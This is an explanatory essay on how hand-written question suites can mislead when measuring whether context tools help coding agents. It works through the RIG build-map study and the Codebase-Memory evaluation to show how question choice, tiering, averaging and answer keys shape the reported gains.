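# The validity of hand-written question suites for testing coding agents

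## What a question suite measures and what is claimed from it

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software repository by reading files, running commands and editing code. A context tool is an add-on that gives the agent information about the repository, such as a search index or a graph of dependencies between components, so that the agent does not have to work this out file by file. Many makers of context tools test whether their tool helps agents by using a question suite, which is a fixed set of questions about one or more repositories, with expected answers, that the evaluators write themselves. In a with/without comparison, they put the same questions to the same agent with the tool and without it. The tool effect is the agent's score with the tool minus its score without it.

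Cherny-Shahar and Yehudai (2026), in *Repository Intelligence Graph*, tested a map of build and test structure with thirty questions per repository. *Codebase-Memory* (2026) compared an agent that could query a stored graph of the code with one that opened and searched files in the usual way. Such a test measures only success on the questions in the suite. Readers usually want to conclude that the tool makes agents better at software work, which needs evidence beyond the score.

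Evaluators prefer questions largely because they take less work to set up and grade than complete coding tasks. To grade a complete task, an evaluator needs the repository at the right commit, an environment in which it builds, and tests that accept every correct change and reject the wrong ones. A question such as "which components depend on this library?" needs only an answer key, which the evaluator can fix before any agent runs and a script can compare with the reply. Another reason is that an agent has to find the components and tests involved before it can change anything. Cherny-Shahar and Yehudai therefore treat structural questions as a proxy for the "where should I look?" phase of development. This is reasonable, but question scores cannot show whether an agent that finds the relevant code more easily also completes more tasks.

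### Where test material comes from

Besides writing questions, evaluators can use past issues or recorded requests. An issue-derived benchmark such as SWE-bench pairs each old bug report with the code change that resolved it. The agent receives the report and writes its own change, which must pass tests. The resolve rate is the share of tasks that pass. Recorded requests come from sessions, which are logged conversations between developers and agents. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects sessions from hundreds of users, and *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes one of several recent methods for turning session logs into runnable tasks.

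Who decides what a test contains depends on where its tasks come from. People who write questions choose the subject, the wording and the mix. When tasks come from past issues, the evaluator doesn't choose the subject, but the tasks cover only work that left usable traces. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, observes that public suites favour projects with mature tests and with issues linked cleanly to merged changes. Recorded requests are closest to what developers want from an agent, but they have no answer key, and the mix varies between products. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, found that new features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, an issue-derived benchmark, but well under half of the messages that developers sent to agents in JetBrains programming tools.

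Hand-written questions are common in language-model benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found newly handcrafted items in 43.3% of them. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

### Four kinds of validity

Researchers sort the ways in which a test result can mislead under several headings, and four of them matter here.

Internal validity is the degree to which an experiment correctly identifies cause and effect. If the runs with the tool also use a newer version of the model, nobody can tell whether the tool caused the higher score.

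Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is claimed to measure. If a suite tests only whether an agent can name build targets, its results give little support to the claim that the agent "understands the architecture".

Content validity concerns whether a test represents all the important aspects of the ability it is meant to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes the alternative as representing only an easily measurable subset. A suite on "repository understanding" with no question about what the code does at run time has a content validity problem, however good its other questions are.

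External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other tasks, repositories and users. A ten-point gain on small C++ projects may disappear in a large Python web application.

These types of validity overlap. Bean and colleagues include content validity in their assessment of construct validity, since a test that omits half of an ability does not measure that ability. Software engineers also use the terms loosely. *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity* (2023) reviewed articles in top-tier journals and found internal and external threats listed under construct validity, so readers of a "threats to validity" section are better off judging each threat by its description than by its heading.

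For a tool effect, internal and external validity can be distinguished more precisely, using definitions that *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias* takes from epidemiology. A result is internally valid when the estimated effect equals the true effect in the sample studied. It is externally valid when the true effect in that sample equals the true effect in the population of interest. A result can have one kind of validity without the other.

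### How well current benchmarks document what they measure

Judging whether a question suite is valid requires knowing what it is supposed to measure and what its tasks contain. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, checked how often coding benchmarks provide that information. They read the publications that introduced nine benchmarks, which they took from the developers' own reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, the newest frontier models in October 2026.

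One benchmark, FrontierSWE, had too little documentation to analyse. Of the remaining eight, two (DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual) had an explicit statement of the ability they measure. For the other six, the researchers had to infer it from the task descriptions. For instance, they labelled SWE-bench Pro "software development capability" based on a sentence about the complexity and diversity of real-world development, although its tasks consist of producing a repository change from an issue description. Seven of the eight use a pass rate as a main metric, and five of those have no other.

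The comparison of what benchmarks record about each task covers seven benchmarks and excludes FrontierCode, whose dataset is not public. Six of the seven give the repository name and four give the programming language. Only two record difficulty. Terminal-Bench estimates the time an expert would need, and SWE-bench Pro has a yes-or-no flag for hard tasks. Category labels are more common but hard to compare, because SWE-Atlas sorts tasks by activity (answering questions about code, refactoring, writing tests) and SWE-bench Pro sorts them by field of knowledge, such as databases or authentication.

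The study by Berndt and colleagues is preliminary and uses a small sample. One author extracted the constructs, with some help from a language model, and the team did not systematically audit how each benchmark's makers had validated it. They say their findings do not show that any benchmark is invalid. Bean and colleagues found better practice in a larger and older sample. In that sample, 78.2% of publications defined what they measured, though nearly half of those definitions were contested, and 53.4% of publications offered some evidence of construct validity. Only 5.7% of that sample concerned code generation, so comparing the two studies does not show a trend.

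If a question suite's makers do not label each question with a category, nobody else can work out how much each kind of question contributes to the score or recompute the score for a different mix of questions.

### The weighting formula

That recomputation takes one line of arithmetic. Sort the questions and the developers' requests into the same categories. Let D_c be the tool effect in category c, let s_c be the share of the suite in that category, and let w_c be its share of real work. Each set of shares adds up to 1. Then:

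- tool effect in the suite = Σ s_c·D_c
- tool effect for the user = Σ w_c·D_c
- error = Σ (s_c − w_c)·D_c

The figures in this example are invented, with effects in percentage points.

| Category | Share of suite | Share of real work | Tool effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies between components | 0.50 | 0.10 | +20 |
| Build and test configuration | 0.30 | 0.20 | +10 |
| What the code does at run time | 0.20 | 0.70 | −2 |

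The suite yields 10 + 3 − 0.4 = 12.6 points, but the user gets 2 + 2 − 1.4 = 2.6 points. The headline figure is 10 points too high even if every measurement in the table is accurate.

A tool can realistically lower an agent's score on some kinds of question. In the *Codebase-Memory* evaluation, the agent with the graph reached 90% of the quality score of the agent without it, using about a tenth of the tokens. In 19 of 31 programming languages, it did better on questions that can be answered by following stored links, such as which functions have the most callers. The graph intentionally omits line-level code, so this advantage does not extend to questions about that code. A suite made up only of caller questions would have given the same tool a higher score.

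The error is zero if the two sets of shares match or if the tool helps equally in every category. The second condition holds because the differences s_c − w_c add up to zero, so a constant effect cancels. For the same reason, the error cannot exceed the gap between the largest and smallest D_c multiplied by half the sum of the absolute differences in shares. Someone who knows the shares only roughly can use this to estimate an upper limit. In the example, the limit is 22 × 0.5 = 11 points, close to the actual error of 10.

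In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) derive the same relation for difficulty instead of category. They compare two models, but the algebra is the same for one agent with and without a tool. They write the score difference as a function of difficulty, average it over the benchmark's questions and over a target mix, and prove that the two averages differ by at most L·W. L is the fastest rate at which the score difference changes along the difficulty scale, and W is the average distance the questions would have to move along that scale to match the target mix. If the true difference is larger than L·W, the benchmark at least gets its sign right. In 10 of the 25 popular benchmarks they examined, W was at least a tenth of the whole scale when the target was an even spread of difficulty. They use an even spread by default when the real mix is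 unknown, so this count doesn't estimate how far those benchmarks are from actual use.

Changing the mix of questions can change the conclusions drawn from a test. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) repeatedly assembled 1,000-question tests under four sampling schemes with different mixes of subjects. Model scores and ranks shifted, and some comparisons between pairs of models reversed. The natural fix is to weight each kind of task by how often it comes up in use, which *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends for organisations whose work concentrates in a few kinds of task.

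However, reweighting cannot supply a D_c for a category in which the suite has no questions. Slinko and colleagues found that 6.1% of messages in longer sessions were requests to explain the project's own code. A suite made up entirely of such questions has s_c = 1 for a category where w_c is about 0.06, so most of what the user experiences depends on effects the suite does not measure. The formula also assumes that D_c is the same in the suite and at work. If the suite's dependency questions happen to be the ones the tool handles best, the estimate has a further error of Σ w_c·(D_c in the suite − D_c at work), which correct category weights do not remove.

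### What a with/without comparison cancels

Asking the same questions with and without the tool controls for some, but not all, of the other influences on the agent's scores. Let b_i be the agent's chance of answering question i correctly without the tool, and b_i + d_i its chance with the tool. Subtracting the first from the second removes b_i. The effect of an obscure wording, a tangled repository or a weak model therefore drops out to the extent that it lowers both scores equally. The result is the average of d_i over the questions in the suite, so it depends on which questions the evaluators chose.

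Suppose developers could ask a thousand questions about a repository, all equally often, and a tool corrects the agent's answers to 100 of them and doesn't affect the rest. The tool's effect over all thousand is 10 percentage points. An evaluator then writes 30 questions, and because the tool's contents are fresh in mind, 20 of them are among the 100 that the tool helps with. The measured effect on this suite is 67 points. The difference comes from the choice of questions, since the agent, repository and prompts were the same in the runs with and without the tool, and the subtraction was correct.

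Shared difficulty cancels in the subtraction, but it still limits how large d_i can be. The tool cannot improve the score on a question that the agent always answers correctly without it, so a suite full of easy questions pushes the tool effect towards zero.

Error bars do not detect bias in the choice of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends computing the difference between two conditions question by question. The same questions tend to be hard under both conditions, so this removes the variation they share. In one of Miller's worked cases, where the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference drops by a third. The method is sound, and suite authors should use it, but it assumes that the questions are a random draw from a larger population, which a hand-written suite is not. The interval describes uncertainty about the kind of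 questions these authors write. Ten times as many questions with the same bias would give a narrower interval around the same 67 points.

Allcott's *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* found this problem on a much larger scale, in an energy-saving programme that American utilities tested in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. Randomisation made the comparison between treated and untreated households valid within each site, but predictions from the first ten sites substantially overstated the effect in the next 101. Utilities in more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly. Utilities also began with households that used more energy. A toolmaker who first tests a tool on the repositories whose problems inspired it may well overstate its effect elsewhere in the same way.

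Evidence of this kind is more limited for coding agents. Jarmak describes two studies in which one team tested whether a retrieval tool, which searches a codebase on the agent's behalf, helps the agent. In a paired comparison across many repositories, the agent did slightly better with the tool; in the other study, it did better without it. The studies differed both in how the team had selected the tasks and in how strictly it made the agent use the tool, so the reversal cannot be attributed to task selection alone, and Jarmak offers it only as an illustration. Cherny-Shahar and Yehudai compare each agent only with itself, but they still list as a threat to their result that the questions they wrote may favour the kind of information their graph holds.

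## A worked example with thirty questions per repository

Cherny-Shahar and Yehudai describe their choices in enough detail for a reader to trace that threat through the whole study. In January 2026 they reported that three coding agents were on average 12.2% more accurate with their build and test map, the Repository Intelligence Graph (RIG), and took 53.9% less time. Both figures follow from the data in the paper, but their meaning for a developer depends on how the researchers chose the questions, sorted them into tiers and averaged the scores.

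### What the map contains

A build system, such as CMake or Maven, turns source files into programs and libraries by following rules in configuration files. Those rules define the project's components and the dependencies between them. In a large project the rules are spread over many files, and a project in several programming languages may use several notations. To work out what depends on a given library, an agent has to find the relevant files, interpret them and combine the information.

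RIG already contains this information. Its main entries are components (the programs, libraries and other outputs of the build), tests, external packages and "aggregators", which are build targets such as "build all" that produce nothing themselves but trigger other steps. Each component, test and aggregator has a short identifier, a list of the entries it depends on, and a pointer to the place in the build files that supports it. Components also list their source files. RIG does not record what happens inside a component, such as which function calls which. The evaluators put the whole map into the agent's context as structured text. The maps averaged about 5,200 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text), and the largest was about 15,000.

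The paper illustrates the benefit of the map with a hard question from the suite: "What components does the MetaFFI top-level aggregator directly depend on?" Without the map, an agent has to find the right target in the CMake files, recognise that it produces nothing itself, read its list of dependencies and trace the names through variables and nested directories. With the map, the agent only has to find one entry and read one field. The question also uses RIG's term "aggregator" for what CMake calls a "custom target", so unless the prompt explains the term, an agent without the map first has to work out what it means.

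### Repositories, agents and scoring

The test used eight repositories. For the seven synthetic ones, the authors had an AI coding assistant write the code to a planned structure, then corrected it by hand and checked that it built and ran. The eighth, MetaFFI, is a real project by the same authors. *MetaFFI* (2025) presents it as a system that lets programs in Go, Python and Java use each other's code. The people who wrote the questions therefore knew the structure of every repository beforehand. This makes a correct answer key easier to write, but the suite includes no repository that an outsider built for other reasons.

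A program called SPADE generates the map automatically, but only for projects that use CMake, which three of the eight do. For the other five, the authors wrote the map by hand in the same format and compared it with what the build produced. Results on those five repositories show what agents can do with a correct map, but not whether software can produce one for Maven or npm projects.

The agents were Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, running late-2025 models. Each agent worked in a copy of the repository with its usual tools and received all thirty questions in one prompt, once with the map and once without. An operator pasted in the prompt by hand because fully automated runs had given unstable results. A script marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a list of acceptable answers. Timing started when the agent received the questions and ended when it had answered all of them,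 so it excludes the time needed to create the map.

The thirty questions fall into three equal difficulty tiers:

- Easy questions are ones that agents can answer reliably without the map, usually by looking at a file or a directory. An example is "How many .cpp files are in src/?"
- Medium questions require an agent without the map to interpret build files, whereas the map contains the answer directly. An example is "Does hello_world depend on utils?"
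- Hard questions require reasoning even with the map. An example is "If utils fails to build, which components are affected?" Each entry in the map lists what it depends on, so the agent has to search for entries that list utils, then for entries that list those, and so on.

### The results in numbers of answers

The 12.2% is a relative gain. It is the average, across the eight repositories, of the rise in accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy without the map. Mean accuracy rose from 86.8% to 96.5%, a tool effect of 9.7 percentage points rather than 12.2. In a set of thirty questions, that is an increase from about 26 correct answers to about 29.

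Three agents answered thirty questions about each repository, so every percentage in the authors' accuracy table corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 90:

| Repository | Description | Map made by | Correct without map (of 90) | Correct with map (of 90) | Reported relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hello_world | Small C++ program | SPADE | 89 | 90 | 1.1% |
| jni | C++, Java and Go combined | SPADE | 82 | 89 | 8.6% |
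| meson | Embedded firmware in C and C++ | Hand | 80 | 88 | 10.2% |
| maven | Java application with ten modules | Hand | 86 | 89 | 3.7% |
| go | Microservices, mainly in Go | Hand | 72 | 87 | 21.5% |
| metaffi | The authors' own framework | SPADE | 74 | 86 | 16.3% |
| npm | Web application in four languages | Hand | 61 | 76 | 24.5% |
| cargo | Compiler or interpreter in Rust | Hand | 81 | 90 | 11.4% |

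In total, the agents gave 625 correct answers out of 720 without the map and 695 with it, so wrong answers fell from 95 to 25. That is a large improvement on these questions and close to the maximum possible gain of 13.2 points, since the agents were already right 86.8% of the time without the map. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes without the map, which would leave less room for improvement.

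Of the 70 additional correct answers, 50 came from the five repositories with hand-written maps, so most of the headline gain comes from maps that a user could not yet generate. Accuracy rose by 11.1 points in those five repositories, against 7.4 points in the three where SPADE made the map. This doesn't show that the hand-written maps were better, because the agents also made more mistakes in those five repositories to begin with. MetaFFI, the only real project, gained 13.3 points, more than the average for the synthetic ones, so there is no sign that the synthetic repositories inflated the result. But a single project that the authors know intimately is weak evidence.

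Averaging relative gains gives more weight to repositories where the agents started badly. The go and npm repositories each gained exactly 15 correct answers, but npm contributes more to the 12.2% because its starting score was lower. *Prompt2Skill* (2026), which reports a 36.1% gain calculated in a similar way, warns explicitly that such figures are not percentage-point gains and that a small baseline score can produce a large relative change. The standard advice in *How not to lie with statistics* is to use the geometric mean for results expressed as ratios to a baseline. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026), which deals with processor performance, goes further and describes such ratios as unnecessary at best. In the RIG study, the choice of average makes little difference, and mistaking a relative gain for percentage points is the larger error. The geometric mean of the accuracy ratios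 gives a gain of 11.7%, and pooling all 720 answers gives 11.2%.

Which agent appears to benefit most depends on the measure. Cursor had the largest average relative gain, at 15.0%, followed by Claude Code at 11.5% and Codex at 10.0%. Cursor also made the most mistakes without the map, 43 out of 240 answers, compared with 26 for each of the others. The map removed a net 65% of Cursor's errors, 73% of Codex's and 88% of Claude Code's, so by that measure Cursor benefited least.

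The time savings are larger than the accuracy gains. The average time for thirty questions fell from 204 seconds to 80, a reduction of 61%. The reported 53.9% is again an average of the percentage reductions for each repository. This makes the tool look slightly worse here, because the smallest project, where there was little time to save, counts as much as the largest.

### How far chance could explain the gains

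Agents give different answers when they repeat the same task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each agent configuration ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, an issue-derived benchmark. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A single-run improvement of two or three points on that benchmark may therefore be noise.

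Cherny-Shahar and Yehudai acknowledge that they have too few repetitions for tight confidence intervals. They write in one place that they repeated the evaluation for each agent and repository, and in another that they ran each combination at least once and repeated selected ones. Even so, chance probably doesn't explain the overall gain on these questions. Cherny-Shahar and Yehudai looked for questions that an agent had answered correctly without the map and incorrectly with it, and found four. If those four come from the same runs as the accuracy table, the map turned 74 wrong answers into right ones and 4 right answers into wrong ones.

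Smaller differences within the study are much less certain. For one agent on one repository, a single answer is worth 3.3 points, and the gain on the maven repository amounts to three answers in total across three agents. The ranking of the agents is also uncertain. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve the same machine-learning program, with 52 runs for each of six combinations of agent and model. The typical variation between identical runs was larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of the six averages. When they compared combinations using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Those percentages do not apply here, because improving a program is quite different from answering questions, but a handful of runs is still a poor basis for concluding that the map helps Cursor more than Codex.

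### What happened in each tier

In relative terms, accuracy rose by 3.7% on easy questions, 19.0% on medium ones and 17.8% on hard ones. The gain was clearly smaller on easy questions than on the other two, but the medium and hard gains are too close to rank with so few runs.

All four answers that got worse came from Cursor, on dependency questions in the medium and hard tiers. Each question required a list of everything that a failure would affect, and Cursor gave only part of the list. In the npm repository, for example, one question was which services and bundles would be affected if a core package failed to build. Without the map, Cursor ran the project's own package commands, read through many configuration files and eventually reached the right answer. With the map, it looked up the core package and followed only the immediate connections. When it was told explicitly to follow the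 dependencies all the way through the map, it produced the full list.

A check of the map showed that it included the missing components, so Cursor had failed to make full use of it. This matters because developers are unlikely to know that the agent needs such an instruction. The errors are rare, occurring in four of Cursor's 240 questions. Still, with the map, Cursor replaced a slow search that happened to be thorough with a quick, incomplete one. A suite with more questions about indirect effects would have given this behaviour more weight.

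### How the design shaped the results

The definition of the medium tier largely explains its large gain. A question belongs there if the build files are awkward to interpret and the map contains the answer. The authors expected the map to help most with such questions, and they comment that the 19.0% gain "matches this intended design". The gain is some evidence that the agents used the map correctly, since they could have ignored or misread it. But it is not evidence that the map helps with moderately difficult questions in general, because the tier excluded any that the map doesn't answer.

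The small gain on easy questions also follows from their definition, since they are the ones agents already answer reliably without the map. The hard questions are more informative because the agent had to reason with the map's contents and could fail, as Cursor did. But even for these, the map always supplied the necessary facts.

The paper gives two accounts of how questions were assigned to tiers, and they are not quite consistent. It defines the tiers by what agents can do without the map and by what the map contains, but it also says the labels were based on the type and amount of reasoning required, "rather than on any particular ...". For example, the question "which function writes the error log?" might be medium based on the reasoning involved, since the agent has to search and follow a few calls. But it does not meet the paper's definition of medium, because the map has no information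 about functions. The tiers are closer to a scale of how much the map helps than of how hard a question is for a developer or an agent.

The same restriction applies to the whole suite. The authors wrote questions about subjects that the map covers, and they say the correct answers "are either present in RIG or can be derived from it". This is fair, since they designed the map to describe build and test structure and wanted to test whether it does so. They also say that readers should interpret the gains as gains in structural understanding at that level. But the abstract gives the 12.2% without this condition, and a reader who sees only that number may assume that the questions cover repositories in general.

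The finding that more complex repositories benefit more needs similar care. Each repository's complexity score is a sum of points: 2 for each component, 10 for each programming language, 3 for each external package, 8 for each level of dependency depth and 5 for each aggregator, plus 15 if there are dependencies between languages. The total is then rescaled so that the most complex repository scores 100. The paper describes these as features that the map states explicitly. A program with two build targets and very intricate algorithms would count as simple. The average relative gain was 1.1% in the low-complexity group, which consists of hello_world alone, 11.0% in the medium group and 17.4% in the high group. This is good evidence that a build map is more useful when a repository has more build structure, but it isn't evidence about other kinds of complexity.

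Even for build structure, the relationship between complexity and accuracy gain is loose. A straight line through the results for each agent and repository accounts for 46% of the variation in gains. The cargo repository has the highest complexity score but gained less than go, which scores about half as much. The paper points to programming languages as an explanation, since the four repositories that combine several language ecosystems gained 17.7% on average and the other four gained 6.6%. Agents also made only 9 mistakes in cargo without the map, compared with 18 in go, and the map eliminated all 9, so cargo could not have gained more.

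The evaluation tasks also influenced the map's format. In describing that format, the authors report trying a more compressed version in which short codes replaced most names and paths. It used fewer tokens, but agents scored lower with it on the evaluation tasks, so the authors kept the longer version. This was a sensible engineering decision, but it means that they used the evaluation tasks to choose between versions of the tool before using such tasks to measure its benefit. With only two known versions, the resulting bias is probably small, though it would grow if a toolmaker tried dozens of formats on the same thirty questions.

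Finally, the authors changed the answer key after seeing agents' answers. They wrote the expected answers in advance, then ran pilot trials and added accepted variants when an agent gave correct information in a form they had not foreseen. After the main runs they reviewed the agents' answers again, especially those marked wrong, and re-scored every run of any question whose key had changed. This corrects real errors, such as when a script rejects "yes" because it expects "true".

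It is hard to tell whether the revisions made the tool effect larger or smaller. The script marked more answers wrong for agents without the map, so reviewers had more potential unfair rejections to find among those agents' answers, and correcting them would make the effect smaller. But the authors do not mention hiding from the reviewers which answers came from runs with the map, and a reviewer who knows may be more generous to one group. They also tightened the wording of some questions at this stage and report re-scoring the existing answers afterwards, but do not mention asking the agents the reworded questions. If they didn't, the script judged some answers against wording the agent had never seen.

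### Recalculating the gain for other mixes of questions

The equal split between tiers was the authors' choice, and they present no data on how often developers or agents face each kind of question. The gains by tier make it possible to estimate what a different split would have produced, using the weighting formula with tiers as the categories:

| Easy / medium / hard | Average relative gain |
|---|---|
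| 10% / 45% / 45% | 16.9% |
| Equal thirds | 13.5% |
| 60% / 20% / 20% | 9.6% |
| 80% / 10% / 10% | 6.6% |

The same agents, map and measurements could have produced a headline gain less than half as large, or one considerably larger. Nobody knows which row is closest to real use. An agent fixing a typo may need only a file name, while one replacing a shared library needs to know everything that depends on it.

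These figures are only a rough guide, as the second row shows. The suite does consist of equal thirds, so the result there should be 12.2%, not 13.5%. The discrepancy arises because relative gains with different baselines do not average correctly. If B_c is the accuracy without the map in tier c, r_c the relative gain and w_c the share of questions, the relative gain for the whole mix is

Σ w_c·B_c·r_c / Σ w_c·B_c

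so each tier should count in proportion to its share multiplied by its starting accuracy. Easy questions have the highest starting accuracy and the smallest gain, and a plain average gives them too little weight.

Even this formula cannot correct the published numbers, because the tier gains are themselves averages of ratios for smaller groups, as the totals in the accuracy table show. Each tier has 240 answers (80 questions for three agents). If the 3.7% gain were the change in the easy tier's total, at most 231 easy answers could have been right without the map, since the total with the map cannot exceed 240. At least 394 of the 625 correct answers would then belong to the other two tiers, where a gain of 17.8% or more would add at least 70. With the eight or nine added in the easy tier, the map would have produced at least 78 more correct answers, but it produced only 70. Each tier's gain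 must therefore be an average over individual agents or repositories, which again gives extra weight to low starting scores.

Reporting the number of correct answers in each tier, with and without the map, would remove the problem, because readers could then calculate the tool effect in percentage points for any mix. The paper does not report these numbers. It also does not give results by subject, although every question has one or more category tags, such as dependencies, external packages or testing. A team that mostly asks about tests therefore cannot work out what the map would do for it.

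### What the safeguards remove

As one of several precautions against biased questions, Cherny-Shahar and Yehudai used a shared template for the questions in all eight repositories. This makes it harder to pick questions for each project that favor the map, but any bias in the template would reappear in every repository. The map didn't lower average accuracy in any of the eight, which is reassuring evidence that the result doesn't depend on the choice of repository. It is much weaker evidence that the questions are fair, because all eight results come from variations on the same set.

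The questions also cover five categories: build system, source analysis, testing, dependency analysis and component identification. The score therefore does not depend on a single kind of lookup, but all five categories are part of what the map describes. Even the example source questions ask only how many files a directory holds or which files a component uses, and an agent can answer both without understanding the code in those files. Adding categories improves content validity only if some of them cover things the map does not describe.

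Fixing the tiers in advance prevents a common bias in comparing them, in which authors who know how the agents did move questions between tiers to get the result they want. But the tiers still depend on the map when the map is part of their definition, and the number of questions in each tier still has to be decided.

Comparing each agent with itself, with and without the map, is the strongest part of the design. The paper also uses this comparison to answer doubts about synthetic repositories, arguing that the same method would measure the improvement on any other project. However, the size of the improvement may differ. A company's repository may have custom build scripts that no map captures fully, or good documentation that makes the map redundant. The paper concedes that the comparison reduces this threat but does not eliminate it.

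They also defend their choice of comparison. The agent without the map had no prepared description of the repository, which they consider the realistic starting point because agents today usually enter a project without one. This comparison shows whether a correct map is better than nothing, but not how much of the gain a short text file listing the main components would have achieved. The authors say that any format with the same information should work equally well, so they would probably expect a sufficiently complete text file to do just as well.

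Publishing the materials is the most promising precaution. The public release includes the questions, accepted answers, maps, synthetic repositories and scoring scripts. Another team could write new questions about the same repositories without looking at the maps, then run the agents again to see whether the gain remains. It could also check how many of the original questions use RIG's terms. Until someone runs such checks, the release makes any bias in the questions detectable but does not reduce it.

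### Structural questions as a stand-in for finding the right place

After listing these precautions, the paper states that its test remains "a human designed suite rather than a naturally occurring workload". It argues that the test is relevant because structural questions stand in for the "where should I look?" phase, which includes working out how far a change would spread.

The argument is plausible for changes that cross component boundaries. If a developer asks an agent to change the interface of a shared library, the agent needs a list of everything that depends on the library, and missing one item can break the build. The argument is weaker for a bug inside a single component. The agent can use the map to find the component and its source files, but it still has to find the faulty function without the map, which has no information about individual functions.

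In the study, speed appears to be the map's more important benefit in this phase. Agents without the map usually found the right place, answering about 87% of the questions correctly, but they took two and a half times as long as agents with it. It is difficult to estimate how much time the map would save in a real task, because the agents answered all thirty questions in one go. An agent without the map can reuse what it learned from the build files for one question when it answers the next, and an agent with the map can read it once for all thirty. A developer's request may raise only one or two such questions, so dividing the average saving of 124 seconds by thirty would not give the saving per question in ordinary work.

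The agents in the study also didn't change any code. The authors accept that their scores measure how efficiently agents extract and reason about structural facts, not overall development productivity. They name feature implementation, bug fixing and large-scale refactoring as the next tasks on which to test the map.

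## Writing questions that do not lean towards the tool

In the RIG study, the map contained or implied the answer to every question, and one question used the map's own term for a build target. A toolmaker can write such questions unintentionally.

### How a question can favour or disfavour a tool

This table uses invented questions and a hypothetical context tool that parses source code and stores which functions call which. The tool can list the callers of any function and gives every function a full name, such as `shop.billing.charge`. Its documentation uses the term "hubs" for functions with many callers.

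| How the question leans | Leaning question | More neutral question |
|---|---|---|
| It follows one of the tool's functions | "List everything that calls `parse_date`, directly or through other functions." | "If `parse_date` starts rejecting two-digit years, what will stop working?" |
| It uses the tool's vocabulary | "Which functions in `billing` are hubs?" | "Which functions in `billing` have the most callers?" |
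| It asks for the form the tool returns | "Give the full name of each function that calls `save_order`." | "Where does the code call `save_order`?" |
| Its answer comes from the tool's data | "How many functions call `send_email`?", with the number copied from the tool | The same question, with the number worked out from the code |
| It needs information the tool leaves out | "What does `parse_date` return for an empty string?" | "Which code passes customers' input to `parse_date`, and what does it get back for an empty field?" |

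An evaluator who writes a question for each of the tool's functions or data fields will produce only questions that the tool can answer in one call, such as "Which functions call `parse_date`?" Such questions are fine if the claim is merely that the tool lists callers quickly. To answer "What will stop working if `parse_date` no longer accepts two-digit years?", an agent needs the same list and then has to read the code to see which callers can pass on a two-digit year. The tool still helps with this second question, but only as much as it would help a developer who wanted to make that change.

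A question worded in the tool's vocabulary can favour the tool even when it asks for the same information as a plainly worded version. An agent with the tool can look up "hub" in the tool's output, while an agent without it has to guess how many callers make a function a hub. The required answer format can also favour the tool. An agent that reads files will naturally reply with a file and line number, which a script that accepts only `shop.billing.charge` will mark wrong.

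Copying answers from the tool's data is the most serious of these faults, because it hides the tool's mistakes. Suppose 16 functions call `send_email`, but the parser misses two of them and the tool reports 14. If the answer key is copied from the tool, an agent that repeats the error gets credit, and one that reads the code carefully and answers 16 does not.

The last row leans against the tool. The tool stores no lines of code, so it cannot show what `parse_date` returns, and a suite full of such questions would make it look useless. If the agent keeps its ordinary file-reading tools, the tool should have almost no effect on these questions. If the tool replaces file reading, the agent may fail questions it could have answered by reading the files, and the result then reflects the loss of file reading as well as the tool's own effect.

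### The twelve questions of Codebase-Memory

The evaluation in *Codebase-Memory*, from March 2026, shows that matching questions to a tool does not guarantee a win. Its authors put twelve questions to the agent with the code graph and to the file-reading agent, about one open-source repository in each of 31 programming languages. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and the graph offered 14 functions. The paper pairs each question with the graph function that mainly answers it:

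| Question | Label | Main function | What the function provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Indexing | `get_graph_schema` | A description of the graph's structure |
| 2–3 | Discovery | `search_graph` | Functions, classes and other named items |
| 4 | Pattern matching | `search_graph` | The same |
| 5 | Code retrieval | `get_code_snippet` | Source code |
| 6 | Code search | `search_code` | Full-text search |
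| 7–8 | Call tracing | `trace_call_path` | Chains of calls |
| 9–10 | Graph query | `query_graph` | Results of a query in a graph language |
| 11 | Object-oriented analysis | `query_graph` | The same |
| 12 | File operations | `get_architecture` | A summary of the architecture |

The paper mentions twelve categories, but its table has nine labels. Two of these, "indexing" and "graph query", name functions of the tool rather than things a developer wants to know. This doesn't prove that the questions were derived from the functions, since they may have been written first and matched to the functions afterwards. But the introduction motivates the tool with the question "What breaks if I change this function?", and the closest match in the suite appears to be call tracing, which is only the first step towards an answer.

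Even with these questions, the agent with the graph scored 0.83 and the file-reading agent 0.92. The graph agent matched or exceeded the other in 19 languages at ranking callers and finding heavily connected functions, though some of these may be ties, since the abstract does not separate ties from wins. The file-reading agent did better in 16 languages on questions that needed full source code, and in 10 on finding every place that calls a function. The overall gap nearly vanished for functional languages such as Haskell and OCaml. It was widest for the C repository, where the graph agent scored 0.58 and the other 1.00, because the repository relies heavily on macros (shorthand that expands into code before compilation) and the graph does not represent them.

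The C result also depended on the answer key, which came from inspecting the code by hand. Copying the answers from the graph would have left the macros out of the key too, and some of the tool's failures might then have counted as successes. The first author graded all the replies, but any bias towards the tool would have narrowed the gap, so it cannot explain why the tool did worse.

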